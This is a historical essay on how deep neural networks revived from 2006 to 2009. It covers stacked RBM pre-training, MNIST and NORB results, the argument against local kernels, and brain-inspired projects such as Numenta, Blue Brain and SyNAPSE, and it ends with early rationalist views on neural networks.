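log P(v) ≥ Σ Q(h|v)·[log P(h) + log P(v|h)] − Σ Q(h|v)·log Q(h|v)

where the sums run over all patterns of features h. Freezing the first layer fixes Q and P(v|h), which leaves only P(h), the probability of each pattern of features, free to change. If the next RBM gives more probability to the patterns that real images produce, the right-hand side rises. The two sides are equal at the moment of freezing, so the model as a whole cannot end up worse than it was then. This guarantee assumes exact training, however, and contrastive divergence is only approximate.

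After this first phase, the network misclassified 2.49% of new digits, a higher error rate than an ordinary SVM's. Fine-tuning then adjusted all the layers together. In an upward pass, the network inferred features from an image, and the program improved the weights that reconstruct the image from those features. In a downward pass, the network generated an image, and the program improved the weights that recover its features. Training took about a week in total.

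Hinton and colleagues compared the result with other methods on MNIST. None of the methods in this table uses any knowledge of images, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect the results:

| Method | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network (the stacked RBMs) | 1.25% |
| SVM | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, two hidden layers | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer | 1.53% |
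| Nearest neighbour | 2.8% |

The network misclassified 15 fewer of the 10,000 test digits than the SVM did. When Hinton and colleagues left the network running for six weeks, its error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. That variation was about as large as its lead, though its error always stayed below the SVM's 1.4%. Methods that used knowledge of images, such as the 2003 network of Simard and colleagues, still did much better.

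The accuracy was therefore a modest advance. It mattered more that a network with three fully connected hidden layers had beaten shallow networks at all, since extra layers had usually made such networks no better or even worse. The network could also run in reverse, generating a variety of handwritten 2s when the label was fixed at "2". Hinton and colleagues recommended this as an easy way to see what the network had learned.

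### Tests of pre-training

Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) brought the method to readers of *Science* in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*. They used it to train autoencoders, networks that must reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, which therefore has to hold a compact code for the input.

One of their tests used artificial drawings of curves. Each drawing had 784 pixels, but six numbers, the coordinates of three points, determined the curve. The autoencoder narrowed in six steps from 784 units to 6 and then widened again. When it started from small random weights, it made no progress and gave the same average picture for every input. After pre-training, it improved rapidly. An autoencoder with a single hidden layer before the code could learn without pre-training, but more slowly.

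Hinton and Salakhutdinov also pre-trained a digit classifier and then fine-tuned it with ordinary backpropagation. Its error rate was 1.2%, compared with 1.4% for an SVM and 1.6% for the best published network trained from random weights. Changing the settings or length of pre-training made no significant difference to the autoencoders, which suggested that a network's initial weights only have to be in the right region.

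Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006), in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, investigated which parts of the recipe were essential. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, summarize the results:

- Pre-trained deep networks made significantly fewer errors than shallow networks or deep ones with random starting weights, even after the team had tried many layer sizes for each.
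- Small autoencoders worked about as well as RBMs, so the method did not depend on Boltzmann machines.
- Training each layer with labels worked less well, probably because a layer then discards information that later layers could have used.

The two groups explained the benefit differently. Hinton and Salakhutdinov stressed that pre-training reduces overfitting, because most of the information in the weights comes from the images and very little from the labels. Bengio and LeCun thought it helped mostly by starting gradient descent near a better solution. Still, a second laboratory had reproduced the effect within months, so the Toronto result was unlikely to be luck.

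Bengio and LeCun also overstated the progress on digit recognition. They credited Hinton's deep belief network with an error rate of 0.95%, but the 2006 paper reports 1.25%. The 0.95% figure in that paper is the error rate of one of LeCun's convolutional networks.

### The argument against local kernels

In a book about kernel machines, Bengio and LeCun argued mainly that kernel methods would not scale up to vision, language, planning and the other abilities of an intelligent agent.

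With the Gaussian kernel from the LIBSVM recipe, an SVM's output is a sum of bumps:

f(x) = b + α₁·K(x, x₁) + … + αₖ·K(x, xₖ)

Each bump sits on one training example, and a negative α turns it into a dip. The kernel is "local" because a bump has almost no effect far from its centre. Along any straight line, a sum of k bumps can cross zero at most 2k times. If the correct answer switches between yes and no 20 times along some line, the SVM needs at least ten bumps, and so at least ten training examples. This is true even if the switches follow a simple pattern, such as a regular wave.

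The parity task is to say whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd, which for two bits is XOR. It is a severe test because flipping any bit reverses the answer, so an example's nearest neighbours all have the opposite label. Bengio and LeCun cite a proof that an SVM with Gaussian bumps of one width needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ bumps to get every case right. That is half of all possible inputs, or 2 bumps for two bits and 536,870,912 for 30 bits.

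A deep network can reuse a part that it already has. It computes the XOR of each pair of bits, then the XOR of each pair of results, and so on. For 30 bits this takes five rounds and 29 copies of a small XOR network. With three units in each copy, that makes 87 units. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* gives these growth rates:

| Model | Parameters needed for parity on n bits grow like |
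|---|---|
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 2ⁿ |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | n² |
| Neural network with about log₂ n layers | n |
| Recurrent network, which reads one bit at a time | a constant |

Images have a similar structure. A pattern of 5 by 5 pixels could be in any of a million places in a million-pixel image. To find it, a kernel machine with one full-size template for each place needs about 10¹² operations, while a detector that looks at only 25 pixels at a time needs 25 million. With two different patterns in independent places, the figures become 10¹⁸ and 50 million, because the kernel machine needs a template for every combination of places.

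The argument is sound but limited. The limit of 2ⁿ⁻¹ applies to perfect solutions, and Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that a much simpler boundary may classify nearly all the examples that occur in practice. Their theorems also cover only local kernels. A designer who understands a task can build a better kernel for it, although Bengio and LeCun objected that this takes human work for every new task.

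Parity is also weak evidence for depth, because a single hidden layer already reduces the growth from 2ⁿ to n². If the Gaussian bumps can be centered anywhere, instead of only on training examples, 31 are enough for 30 bits, so parity mainly shows the limits of fixed templates. To argue for depth, Bengio and LeCun relied on theorems showing that removing one layer from a logic circuit can make the number of gates needed grow exponentially. They could not prove that the tasks of an intelligent agent have this property.

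Finally, the argument is about what a network can represent. Gradient descent might still fail to find the right weights.

### A test on photographs of toys

Bengio and LeCun backed up the theory with an experiment on NORB, a public set of photographs of 50 toys. The program had to tell animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars apart. It trained on half of the toys and had to recognize the other half from many angles and in different lighting. In a harder version, the toys varied in position and size against cluttered backgrounds, and a sixth category contained only background. These were the error rates:

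| Method | Plain background | Cluttered background |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Convolutional network with an SVM in place of its last layer | 5.9% | 5.9% |

On the cluttered images, the SVM made six times as many errors as the network. The network reached an error rate of 7.5% in about a fifth of the SVM's computing time. It used ordinary backpropagation without pre-training. Huang and LeCun had already published many of these results in 2006.

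This was the period's most favourable result for neural networks, but the comparison was not quite fair. The SVM received raw pixels, most of which showed background, so even Bengio and LeCun did not find its failure surprising. A vision researcher of the time would have given the SVM hand-designed features instead. The network also had knowledge of images built into its connections. Still, the experiment shows that learned features were far better than raw pixels. The last row of the table supports this, because the SVM did very well once it used the network's features.

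### Film ratings, language and graphics cards

Netflix, then a DVD rental company, was offering a million dollars for a program that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% better than its own system. In 2007 Salakhutdinov, Andriy Mnih and Hinton trained RBMs on its more than 100 million ratings. The RBMs did slightly better than carefully tuned versions of a standard method, and a combination of the two was more than 6% better than Netflix's system. This large commercial data set was very different from handwritten digits, but the RBMs had only one hidden layer, so their success was not evidence for deep networks.

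In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a single network on several language tasks at once, such as labelling parts of speech and finding names. Researchers had usually built a separate system for each task. The network also learned from unlabelled text to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. According to the annotated reading list of the Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, people were at first sceptical of the performance reported in a longer 2011 paper. According to the same list, a network from Bengio's group modelled language much better than the standard methods by 2003, after training on 15 million words.

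Slow training was still an obstacle. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, counted the weights in four recent networks of this type and found between 1.6 and 3.8 million. They wanted to train one with 100 million, which would take several weeks on an ordinary processor, so they used a graphics card with 240 small processing cores. Training an RBM mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, work that the cores can share. Moving data to and from the card is slow, so they kept all the weights in the card's memory and transferred the training examples in large batches.

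For large networks, the graphics card was up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor, and the network with 100 million weights took about a day to train. The card trained an RBM with 45 million weights on a million examples in 29 minutes, compared with more than a day on the processor. Raina and colleagues thought larger networks might perform much better, but they measured only speed. Their paper came out too late to inform anyone writing in 2008, although such cards were already common in desktop computers.

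### Who took notice

By the end of 2007, outsiders could learn about this work without reading technical papers. In a talk at Google that year, which is on YouTube, Hinton explained how to train an autoencoder on handwritten digits one layer at a time.

NIPS also gave the subject more room than its reputation for rejecting such papers suggests. Hinton taught an official tutorial on deep belief networks at the 2007 conference. His group organized an unofficial session after NIPS turned down its papers, but the conference programme's *Neuro Thursday* page still advertised it as a "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting" on the afternoon of 6 December.

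The next day, LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, accused the NIPS community of having an "acute convexivitis epidemic". He pointed out that speech and handwriting recognition already relied on nonconvex methods because they worked better. He argued that backpropagation was unreliable mainly in small networks. He advised making the network much larger than necessary and penalizing large weights, and said that different starting points then gave very similar results. He answered the complaint that only he could train convolutional networks by naming Mike O'Neill, a programmer who had posted his own version on a website for software developers.

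Some researchers who had favored other methods became interested in deep networks. Weston had co-edited the book on kernel machines in which Bengio and LeCun criticized them. Ng, who had told his Stanford students that he did not use neural networks, co-wrote the 2009 paper on graphics cards. In June 2009 the International Conference on Machine Learning held an official workshop on the subject. The announcement (ICML 2009) mentions a "notable advance" in learning features with deep networks. The speakers included Ng and Francis Bach, an expert on kernels and convex optimization, who spoke about convex methods for learning layers of features.

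The revival was still limited to individual researchers and workshops, and most of the field carried on as before. Computer vision was especially slow to change, as LeCun's rejection in 2011 shows.

### How strong the evidence was in 2008

By the end of 2008, an attentive reader had good reason to drop two common beliefs. Two laboratories had disproved the belief that nobody could train fully connected networks with many layers. The NORB results contradicted the belief that SVMs had made neural networks obsolete, as did Caruana's comparison from that summer, in which small networks and SVMs did about equally well.

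The evidence that neural networks would lead to general intelligence was much weaker. Most tests used small images or artificial data, and progress on MNIST had nearly stopped. The best network in Bengio and LeCun's survey misclassified 0.39% of digits, one fewer in 10,000 than the 2003 record. Bengio and LeCun wrote that research on deep networks was in its infancy and that better ways to train them remained to be discovered. Hinton and colleagues noted that their digit network had about as many parameters as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex. They inferred that matching human vision might require much bigger networks, but nobody had yet trained one on a comparably hard task.

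The results justified uncertainty about what deep networks could do. A reader could still reasonably have bet against them, but not with great confidence.

Pre-training, the technique that started the revival, turned out to be less important than it seemed, because better starting weights and rectified units had made it mostly unnecessary by 2011. A sceptic in 2008 who doubted that Boltzmann machines were the key to intelligence was probably right, but would have been wrong to conclude that deep networks had no future. LeCun's advice to use large networks, plenty of labelled data and ordinary backpropagation was a better guide to what came next, and his slides drew on results that were already public in 2007.

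## Brain-inspired AI programmes founded in the 2000s and what became of them

In 2008 the best-known attempts to build a brain-like machine included those of the inventor Jeff Hawkins, who had written a popular book about how the brain works, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who was simulating brain tissue on a supercomputer. Another was an IBM simulation at half the scale of a mouse's brain, which BBC News had reported on. These projects had little to do with Hinton, LeCun or Bengio. The people behind them looked to the brain for guidance, unlike most machine learning researchers, who relied on statistics.

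People often lump these programmes together with deep learning. But there were three separate bets:

- **Copying anatomy:** reproduce the brain's neurons and wiring in enough detail, and intelligence should follow.
- **Borrowing principles:** find out which methods the brain uses, such as prediction or learning from reward, and build them into a machine that otherwise need not resemble a brain.
- **Training large networks by gradient descent:** let backpropagation set the weights, whether or not real neurons learn that way.

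### Numenta and hierarchical temporal memory

Hawkins theorised that the brain stores sequences of events and recalls them to predict what comes next, according to CIO Insight's *Emerging Tech*. He published the theory in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, and founded the company Numenta in March 2005 to build intelligent machines based on it. According to The Register's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014), many of the most prominent people in AI appeared to have read the book, and Numenta's technology might "trounce" that of Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

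Numenta called its design hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) and revised it over the years. The mid-2010s version rests on a theory from Hawkins and Ahmad's *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2015). A unit in an ordinary neural network adds up all its inputs at once. Hawkins and Ahmad propose that each branch of a real neuron recognizes its own patterns, which lets the cell predict when it is about to fire.

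Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, tested a network of 2,048 columns with 32 cells each. It works like this:

1. Each input, such as a letter, turns on the 40 columns that match it best.
2. If some cells in an active column had predicted the input, only those cells fire. If none had, all 32 fire.
3. Each cell has several branches, with connections from other cells. When more than 15 connections on one branch are active together, the cell predicts that it will fire next.
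4. When a prediction comes true, the network strengthens the active connections on the branch responsible and weakens the inactive ones. After a surprise, it strengthens the branch that came closest to predicting the input.

A new connection starts with a strength of 0.21 and gains 0.1 with each repetition. It has no effect until its strength exceeds 0.5, which takes three repetitions.

In a network trained on the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, what follows C depends on the first letter. B activates the same columns in both sequences, but which cells fire within them depends on whether A or X came before. Those cells lead to different cells for C, which predict D or Y. If B arrives without any context, all the cells in its columns fire, and the network predicts both continuations. With 32 cells per column, choosing one cell from each of 40 columns gives 32⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰, so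 the network is unlikely to run out of ways to represent context.

Cui and colleagues compared HTM with several other methods, including Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's LSTM:

| Test | HTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | 100% correct | 100% correct, with a large enough store of past data |
| The same, with random symbols inside the sequences during training | About 50% | Slightly better |
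| The same, after removal of up to 30% of the cells | No loss | Rapid loss |
| Artificial grammar | 98.4% correct | 100% correct |
| Demand for New York taxis, 2.5 hours ahead | About equal | About equal |
| The same, after an artificial change in traffic | Lower error | Higher error |

HTM processed each item only once and used the same settings throughout, while the team tuned LSTM by hand and usually had to retrain it on stored data. These were advantages for streaming data. But the LSTM had only 20 cells, and Numenta's own staff ran the comparison. They had not tried HTM on speech or video. Although HTM stands for "hierarchical temporal memory", the network had only one level. The connections from the input to the columns also stayed fixed, so in these tests HTM learned the order of its inputs but no new features.

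Numenta also built a benchmark for spotting anomalies, such as signs that a machine is about to fail. A program that never raises an alarm scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016), HTM scores 65.3, ahead of programs from Twitter and Etsy. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019) lists a score of 70.1 for a version of HTM. These scores may not mean much, because *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) names Numenta's benchmark among several popular ones with problems such as wrong labels and tasks that are too easy. On some of Yahoo's data, a single line of code could match much of what a complex neural network achieved.

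In a 2014 question-and-answer session, reproduced in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun said that Hawkins had the right intuition and agreed that AI would need hierarchy and prediction over time. But he said that Hawkins had greatly underestimated how hard it is to turn such ideas into working systems, and he asked whether HTM was minimizing any objective function. Cui and colleagues concede that they did not derive their learning rule from one, and that other formulas might work as well or better. Backpropagation needs an overall error to reduce, and without one it is hard to know how to improve a network with many layers.

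Numenta now earns part of its income from deep learning, and Intel advertises Numenta's software as a way to run trained deep networks faster. The ideas Hawkins set out in *On Intelligence* (2004) continue in a new design. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a system of many modules, each modelled on a column of the cortex, which learn the shapes of objects as their sensors move over them. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tests the first such system and reports that it compares favourably with deep learning in the amount of computation it needs, but presents the result as a demonstration of potential.

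### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram based his approach on the brain's anatomy. He was already well known among neuroscientists for experiments on how the timing of two neurons' signals changes the connection between them. In 2005 IBM and his institution, the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, agreed to simulate the brain on IBM's Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest computer, in a project Markram called Blue Brain.

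Markram's group measured the electrical behaviour of many types of neuron in the laboratory and built a model of each, with hundreds of interacting compartments per neuron. The wiring was a bigger problem because nobody had mapped it. Markram assumed that connections form at random wherever the branches of two neurons touch, according to *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. Seung points out that experiments had already found exceptions to this rule.

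In a 2009 lecture, Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years. In *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a conscious machine that would search the Internet by itself "like a Pinocchio".

Seung thought the project's most serious weakness was that it had no clear test of success. A simulation can produce activity that looks like a brain's without doing anything that a brain does. He also compared the project with work on a roundworm that has only about 300 neurons. Biologists had known the worm's wiring for years, but nobody had simulated its whole nervous system, partly because they lacked good models of its neurons. That was a good reason to doubt that anyone would simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons by 2019.

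In 2013 the European Commission nevertheless awarded Markram $1.3 billion for a successor, the Human Brain Project. Two years later the project was in disarray, according to *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015). Critics blamed its managers and unrealistic goals, and the article also blames officials in Brussels for putting politics ahead of science.

More computing power did not solve the basic problem. A researcher on the project writes in *Not Ready for Real Neural Nets* that it could simulate 500 million simplified neurons in real time, but "we don't really know how to take advantage of that". The neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall offers a reason in *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*. Simulations work for weather and galaxies, but a brain exists to take in information about the world and move a body through it, so a simulated brain with no eyes or limbs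 may reveal little about what its activity is for.

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain at the end of 2024, and neither had simulated a human brain. They produced databases, software and detailed models of small pieces of brain tissue that are useful to neuroscientists, but no leading AI system was developed from either project.

### SyNAPSE and the cat that chased nothing

In November 2008 IBM won funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, through its SyNAPSE programme. DARPA wanted "neuromorphic" electronics, meaning circuits modelled on neurons. In its call for proposals, it estimated that programmable machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological ones in complex environments. An ordinary computer keeps its memory separate from its processor and constantly moves data between them, while the brain stores and processes information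 in the same place.

Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team, argued in his announcement that reverse engineering the brain was perhaps "the cheapest and quickest way" to build machines as robust and versatile as the mind (Modha, 2008). He said that ordinary AI research starts with a problem and looks for an algorithm, whereas his team would find the brain's algorithm first and look for problems later. He believed that "spiking" units, which send brief pulses as real neurons do, were a key to that algorithm.

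The simulations grew quickly, from 8 million neurons in December 2006 to 58 million in April 2007. In November 2009, Modha (2009) announced a "cat-scale" simulation with 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. It ran on 147,456 processors at 1/83 of real speed. He forecast that a near real-time simulation on the scale of the human cortex might be possible in 2019. The arithmetic is simple. The machine performed 0.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and simulated about 4.5% as much as a human cortex contains, so a full-size version in real time would need

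0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 83 / 0.045 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁵ × 1,000 ≈ 10¹⁸ operations per second

and supercomputers were on course to reach that speed in about ten years.

Modha acknowledged that this was a forecast about computers rather than intelligence. His team could deliver a stimulus to the model and watch activity spread through it in patterns resembling those in real brains. But when a film of the simulation showed the letters "IBM" passing through the network, he warned that the network was not learning the logo. He also wrote that the cat-scale simulation did not behave like a cat, and that neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire up a mind.

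In an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, which he copied to reporters, Markram called the announcement a scam and a deception of the public. He also called it a "PR stunt", according to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*. He objected that Modha's simulated neurons were far too simple, with no branches and none of the detail in Blue Brain's.

IEEE Spectrum defended Modha's work as a feat of computing. Spreading such a large simulation so evenly across 147,456 processors was hard, and the Gordon Bell Prize, which the work won, is for high-performance computing. Nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly's brain reacting to sugar water.

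Markram was right that IBM had not simulated a cat's brain, but his complaint also applied to his own project, Blue Brain. Seung asked how anyone would know that it was any closer to a real brain. Adding detail improves a simulation only if those details matter, and neither group had a task that could test whether theirs did. Hinton's group had a much less ambitious goal in 2006, but it could test its network against an SVM at reading digits and see which made fewer errors.

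SyNAPSE did produce hardware. Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* reports that DARPA had spent about $53 million on IBM's part of the programme by 2014. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) reports a chip with more than 5 billion transistors and 250 million synapses that used about a hundredth of the power of conventional chips for complex processing. In 2009 Modha had envisaged chips with 10 billion synapses each, 40 times as many. His website in 2026 features a later chip, NorthPole, mainly for running large language models quickly and cheaply. Like Numenta, he ended up helping to run networks that other people train by gradient descent.

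### Vicarious

Vicarious was an offshoot of Numenta, where its co-founder Dileep George had been technical lead. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, Hawkins wanted to concentrate on learning over time, while George wanted to get vision right first and left to start Vicarious in 2010. In 2014 George still thought Hawkins's book was largely right about hierarchy, memory, time and attention. By then he had raised $40 million from investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

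George's team built a model of vision that represents an object's outline separately from its surface, an idea it took from studies of the visual cortex. In 2017 the team reported in *Science* that the model could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, after training on far fewer examples than a deep network needs. Most brain-inspired projects achieved less. But the approach did not spread to harder problems, and deep networks met their need for examples by training on vastly more data. In 2022 a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought Vicarious, and George's research group moved to DeepMind.

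### DeepMind and Legg's forecasts

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A few months earlier, while working among neuroscientists at University College London, Legg had forecast the arrival of human-level AI in his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He thought roughly human-level AI would most likely arrive in 2025. The average of his probability distribution was 2028, and he gave a 90% probability to its arriving between 2018 and 2036.

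He gave two main reasons. The first was that he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, so computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". (The first machine to reach 10¹⁸ on the standard test arrived in 2022, about two years later than he predicted.) The second was the recent speed-up in training deep belief networks on graphics cards.

His other reason was evidence that the brain uses reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. In a version called temporal difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate V of how much reward to expect from each situation. After every step it computes

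δ = reward + γ·V(new situation) − V(old situation)

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose that the agent expected a total of 5, then received a reward of 1 and reached a situation worth 6. Ignoring γ, δ is 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, so things went better than expected, and the agent raises its estimate for the old situation. Neuroscientists had found that cells releasing the chemical dopamine seem to signal this same quantity.

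Legg was much less hopeful about neuroscientists' research on the cortex, which he doubted would be of much use to AI for at least five years. He guessed that deep belief networks or similar models would instead become good enough within ten years to perform the cortex's function.

In the comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the early rationalists, asked how Legg could put 90% on such a narrow range when equally well-informed people disagreed, as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum strongly did. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and AI, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that this might be a biased sample. In a later interview, Legg still gave human-level AI even odds of arriving by 2028, but gave it a 90% chance only by 2050, a far wider range.

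The forecast has otherwise changed little. Losey (2023) reports in *Shane Legg's Vision* that Legg still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives the same odds for an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, and says Legg expects systems that cover the full range of human thought three to six years after that. His most likely year, 2025, has passed, and 2028 is still to come. Legg's forecast has held up much better than Markram's promise made in the same year.

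### Computing power or neuroscience?

DeepMind's first famous result, in 2013, was a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. It combined reinforcement learning with a convolutional network trained by gradient descent to reduce errors like δ. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined company makes the Gemini models.

Some writers on LessWrong argue that DeepMind succeeded mainly because computers got faster. They say that most of its brain-inspired research had no influence on today's leading models, and that the transformer, the design those models use, draws very little on neurobiology.

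The best reply is in Legg's own post, where he wrote that faster computers were available to everyone and the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Many people had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with general intelligence, but he considered the discovery that the brain relies on it a "good hint" that they were wrong. On this account, each such hint narrowed the search, and neuroscience helped DeepMind decide how to use its computing power.

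The reply is partly convincing. Reinforcement learning did turn out to matter, and laboratories now also use it to train language models. But computer scientists had worked out temporal difference learning before anyone connected it with dopamine, so the brain research confirmed an existing method. The part of the Atari program that learned to process images came from LeCun's line of work. Neuroscience seems to have given Legg confidence in a neglected method, while the results came mostly from gradient descent and more computing power.

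### What a sceptic could have known in 2008

Of the three approaches, training large networks by gradient descent was by far the most successful. Borrowing principles from the brain achieved very little unless someone combined them with gradient descent, as DeepMind did. It could also be slow. O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI* describes how Hinton had an idea in 1973, based on synapses that change at different speeds, and published a major paper on it only in 2016. Copying the brain's anatomy has contributed almost nothing to AI so far. In a panel discussion at CBMM, MIT's centre for research on brains, minds and machines, one speaker said he had believed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but that he no longer really believed it.

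Vicarious and DeepMind did not exist in 2008, so a writer that year can't be blamed for overlooking them. The public could see Hawkins's book, Blue Brain and the start of SyNAPSE. Modha spoke in October 2008 at the Singularity Summit, the conference organized by Yudkowsky's institute. It was right to doubt that imitating the brain's wiring would produce a mind, and Yudkowsky's argument that resemblance to a brain is no reason to expect intelligence was a fair answer to such projects.

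Hinton, LeCun and Bengio also took some inspiration from the brain, but they judged their networks by error rates, and the case for those networks did not depend on any likeness to neurons. A sceptic could therefore reject the most visible champions of brain-like AI for good reasons and still miss deep learning entirely. Shane Legg distinguished between the two at the end of 2009, when he told a reader that Jeff Hawkins's *On Intelligence* was fun but contained nothing very original, and recommended the papers of Hinton and Bengio.

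## What early rationalists wrote about the prospects of neural networks, 1998 to 2008

Yudkowsky was arguing about neural networks by September 1998, when he had just turned 19. Over the next ten years he made four main claims about them. Here they are in order of strength, starting with the most modest:

- Backpropagation works well on many practical problems.
- A network's likeness to the brain is no reason to expect intelligence from it.
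- Neural networks are an old idea that people still sell as a revolution.
- Anyone who tries to build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence should expect to fail.

A reader could accept everything on this list except the last item and still expect neural networks to lead to general intelligence.

### Neither logic nor networks, 1998 to 2002

In 1998 Emmanuel Charpentier wrote to a mailing list that artificial networks were very simple yet very effective at some tasks, and that one could easily predict that memory, imagination and intuition would emerge from them. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, replied that both approaches in his title were "flat wrong". Classical AI researchers tried to build thought out of symbols and rules, and connectionists hoped to get it from a neural network. He wrote that thought does not appear by magic in either, and that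 people have to program it "BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK". He recommended as a model Douglas Hofstadter's program Copycat, which breaks analogy down into smaller operations.

This is the plainest expression of doubt in these texts about what neural networks could do, and Yudkowsky offered no evidence for it. He said that others had argued the point many times and that he did not intend to argue it again.

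Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI who had co-written *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book on the limits of early neural networks, also rejected both extremes in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* (1991). He thought a scientific education leads people to expect a simple, compact explanation of everything, including intelligence.

Yudkowsky sounded friendlier to neural networks in 2001. Spike Jones had remarked that he heard little about them any more, although they had seemed promising 12 years earlier. In *Re: Chunking intelligence functions*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the field "never lived up to its initial hype but is still thriving today", and he called Minsky and Papert's verdict on it "incredibly premature". Few people at NIPS would have called the field thriving in 2001. But Yudkowsky singled out attempts to make networks more like real neurons,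 so he may not have been thinking of Hinton's kind of work.

Yudkowsky's most careful statement on the subject is in his 2002 theory of general intelligence. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as an equation explains the motion of planets. He thought that intelligence needs many specialized parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body. He wrote that those who had boasted early on that neural networks shared the human brain's parallel architecture should have compared them to an earthworm's brain at most.

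In the same paper he distinguished "general" from "generic" intelligence. Neural networks were not generally intelligent, but they were generic tools that people could train on any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". A gradient is shallow enough if the learner can reach a solution by small steps, each a little better than the last, and a faster computer can manage a steeper one.

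Put this way, the capability question depends on how hard it is to reach general intelligence and how much computing power people can afford. Yudkowsky gave no figure for either. He assumed that standalone methods such as neural networks could at most help support the early stages of a larger system.

The paper came out in print only in 2007, and a year later he wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he no longer stood by all of it. He recalled that when he wrote the paper, he believed he was against humanlike designs for AI but was still looking to the human brain for inspiration.

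### An old idea with good marketing

On 12 October 2007 Yudkowsky published a post about people who try to think "outside the box" and all arrive at the same ideas. He wrote that outsiders who want a revolutionary idea for AI always come up with neural networks. He called this a cached thought, his term from *Cached Thoughts* for an answer that people retrieve from memory instead of working it out. The idea, he added, was three decades old and had produced no general intelligence.

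The joke is aimed at the claim that the idea is new. But anyone who reads that an idea is thirty years old and has not produced general intelligence will probably conclude that it never will. Yudkowsky addressed that inference a year later, on 17 November 2008, in a long post on whether AI should be logical or connectionist. He wrote that networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, but he did not think this fact alone justified any conclusion.

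In the 2008 post, he mainly criticised an argument he had heard from supporters of networks, that logical AI has failed, networks are the opposite of logic, and therefore networks will succeed. This argument works only if there are just two options. If exactly one of 1,000 equally likely designs works, ruling out one raises the chance of each of the others from 0.1% to only 0.1001%.

Yudkowsky named this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, after an imaginary alchemist who coats lead with yellow icing because gold is yellow. He thought salesmen had made the fallacy persuasive by presenting networks as a revolt against cold logic and leaving out the mathematics. He liked the mathematics itself. He explained backpropagation correctly, called it ridiculously simple in hindsight, and said that it turned out "to work well in real life on a wide class of tractable problems". He wrote that it was to the logic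 in the standard example about Socrates being mortal as Newton was to Aristotle. He also found a network easier to analyse than a logic system that depends on its human operators.

In the same post, Yudkowsky flatly predicted that symbolic AI systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon. He made no matching prediction about neural networks.

He gave several examples of work that belonged to neither side. Bayesian networks are parallel and distributed, as neural networks are supposed to be, but their users can prove them correct from the axioms of probability. A commenter pointed out that Bayesian networks were 23 years old. He had also seen a video of a robot that learned to run in about a minute, controlled by around twenty artificial neurons. The robot's builders had copied the neurons from biology and given each one its own name and equation. He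 was impressed, and stressed that the builders knew how the network worked.

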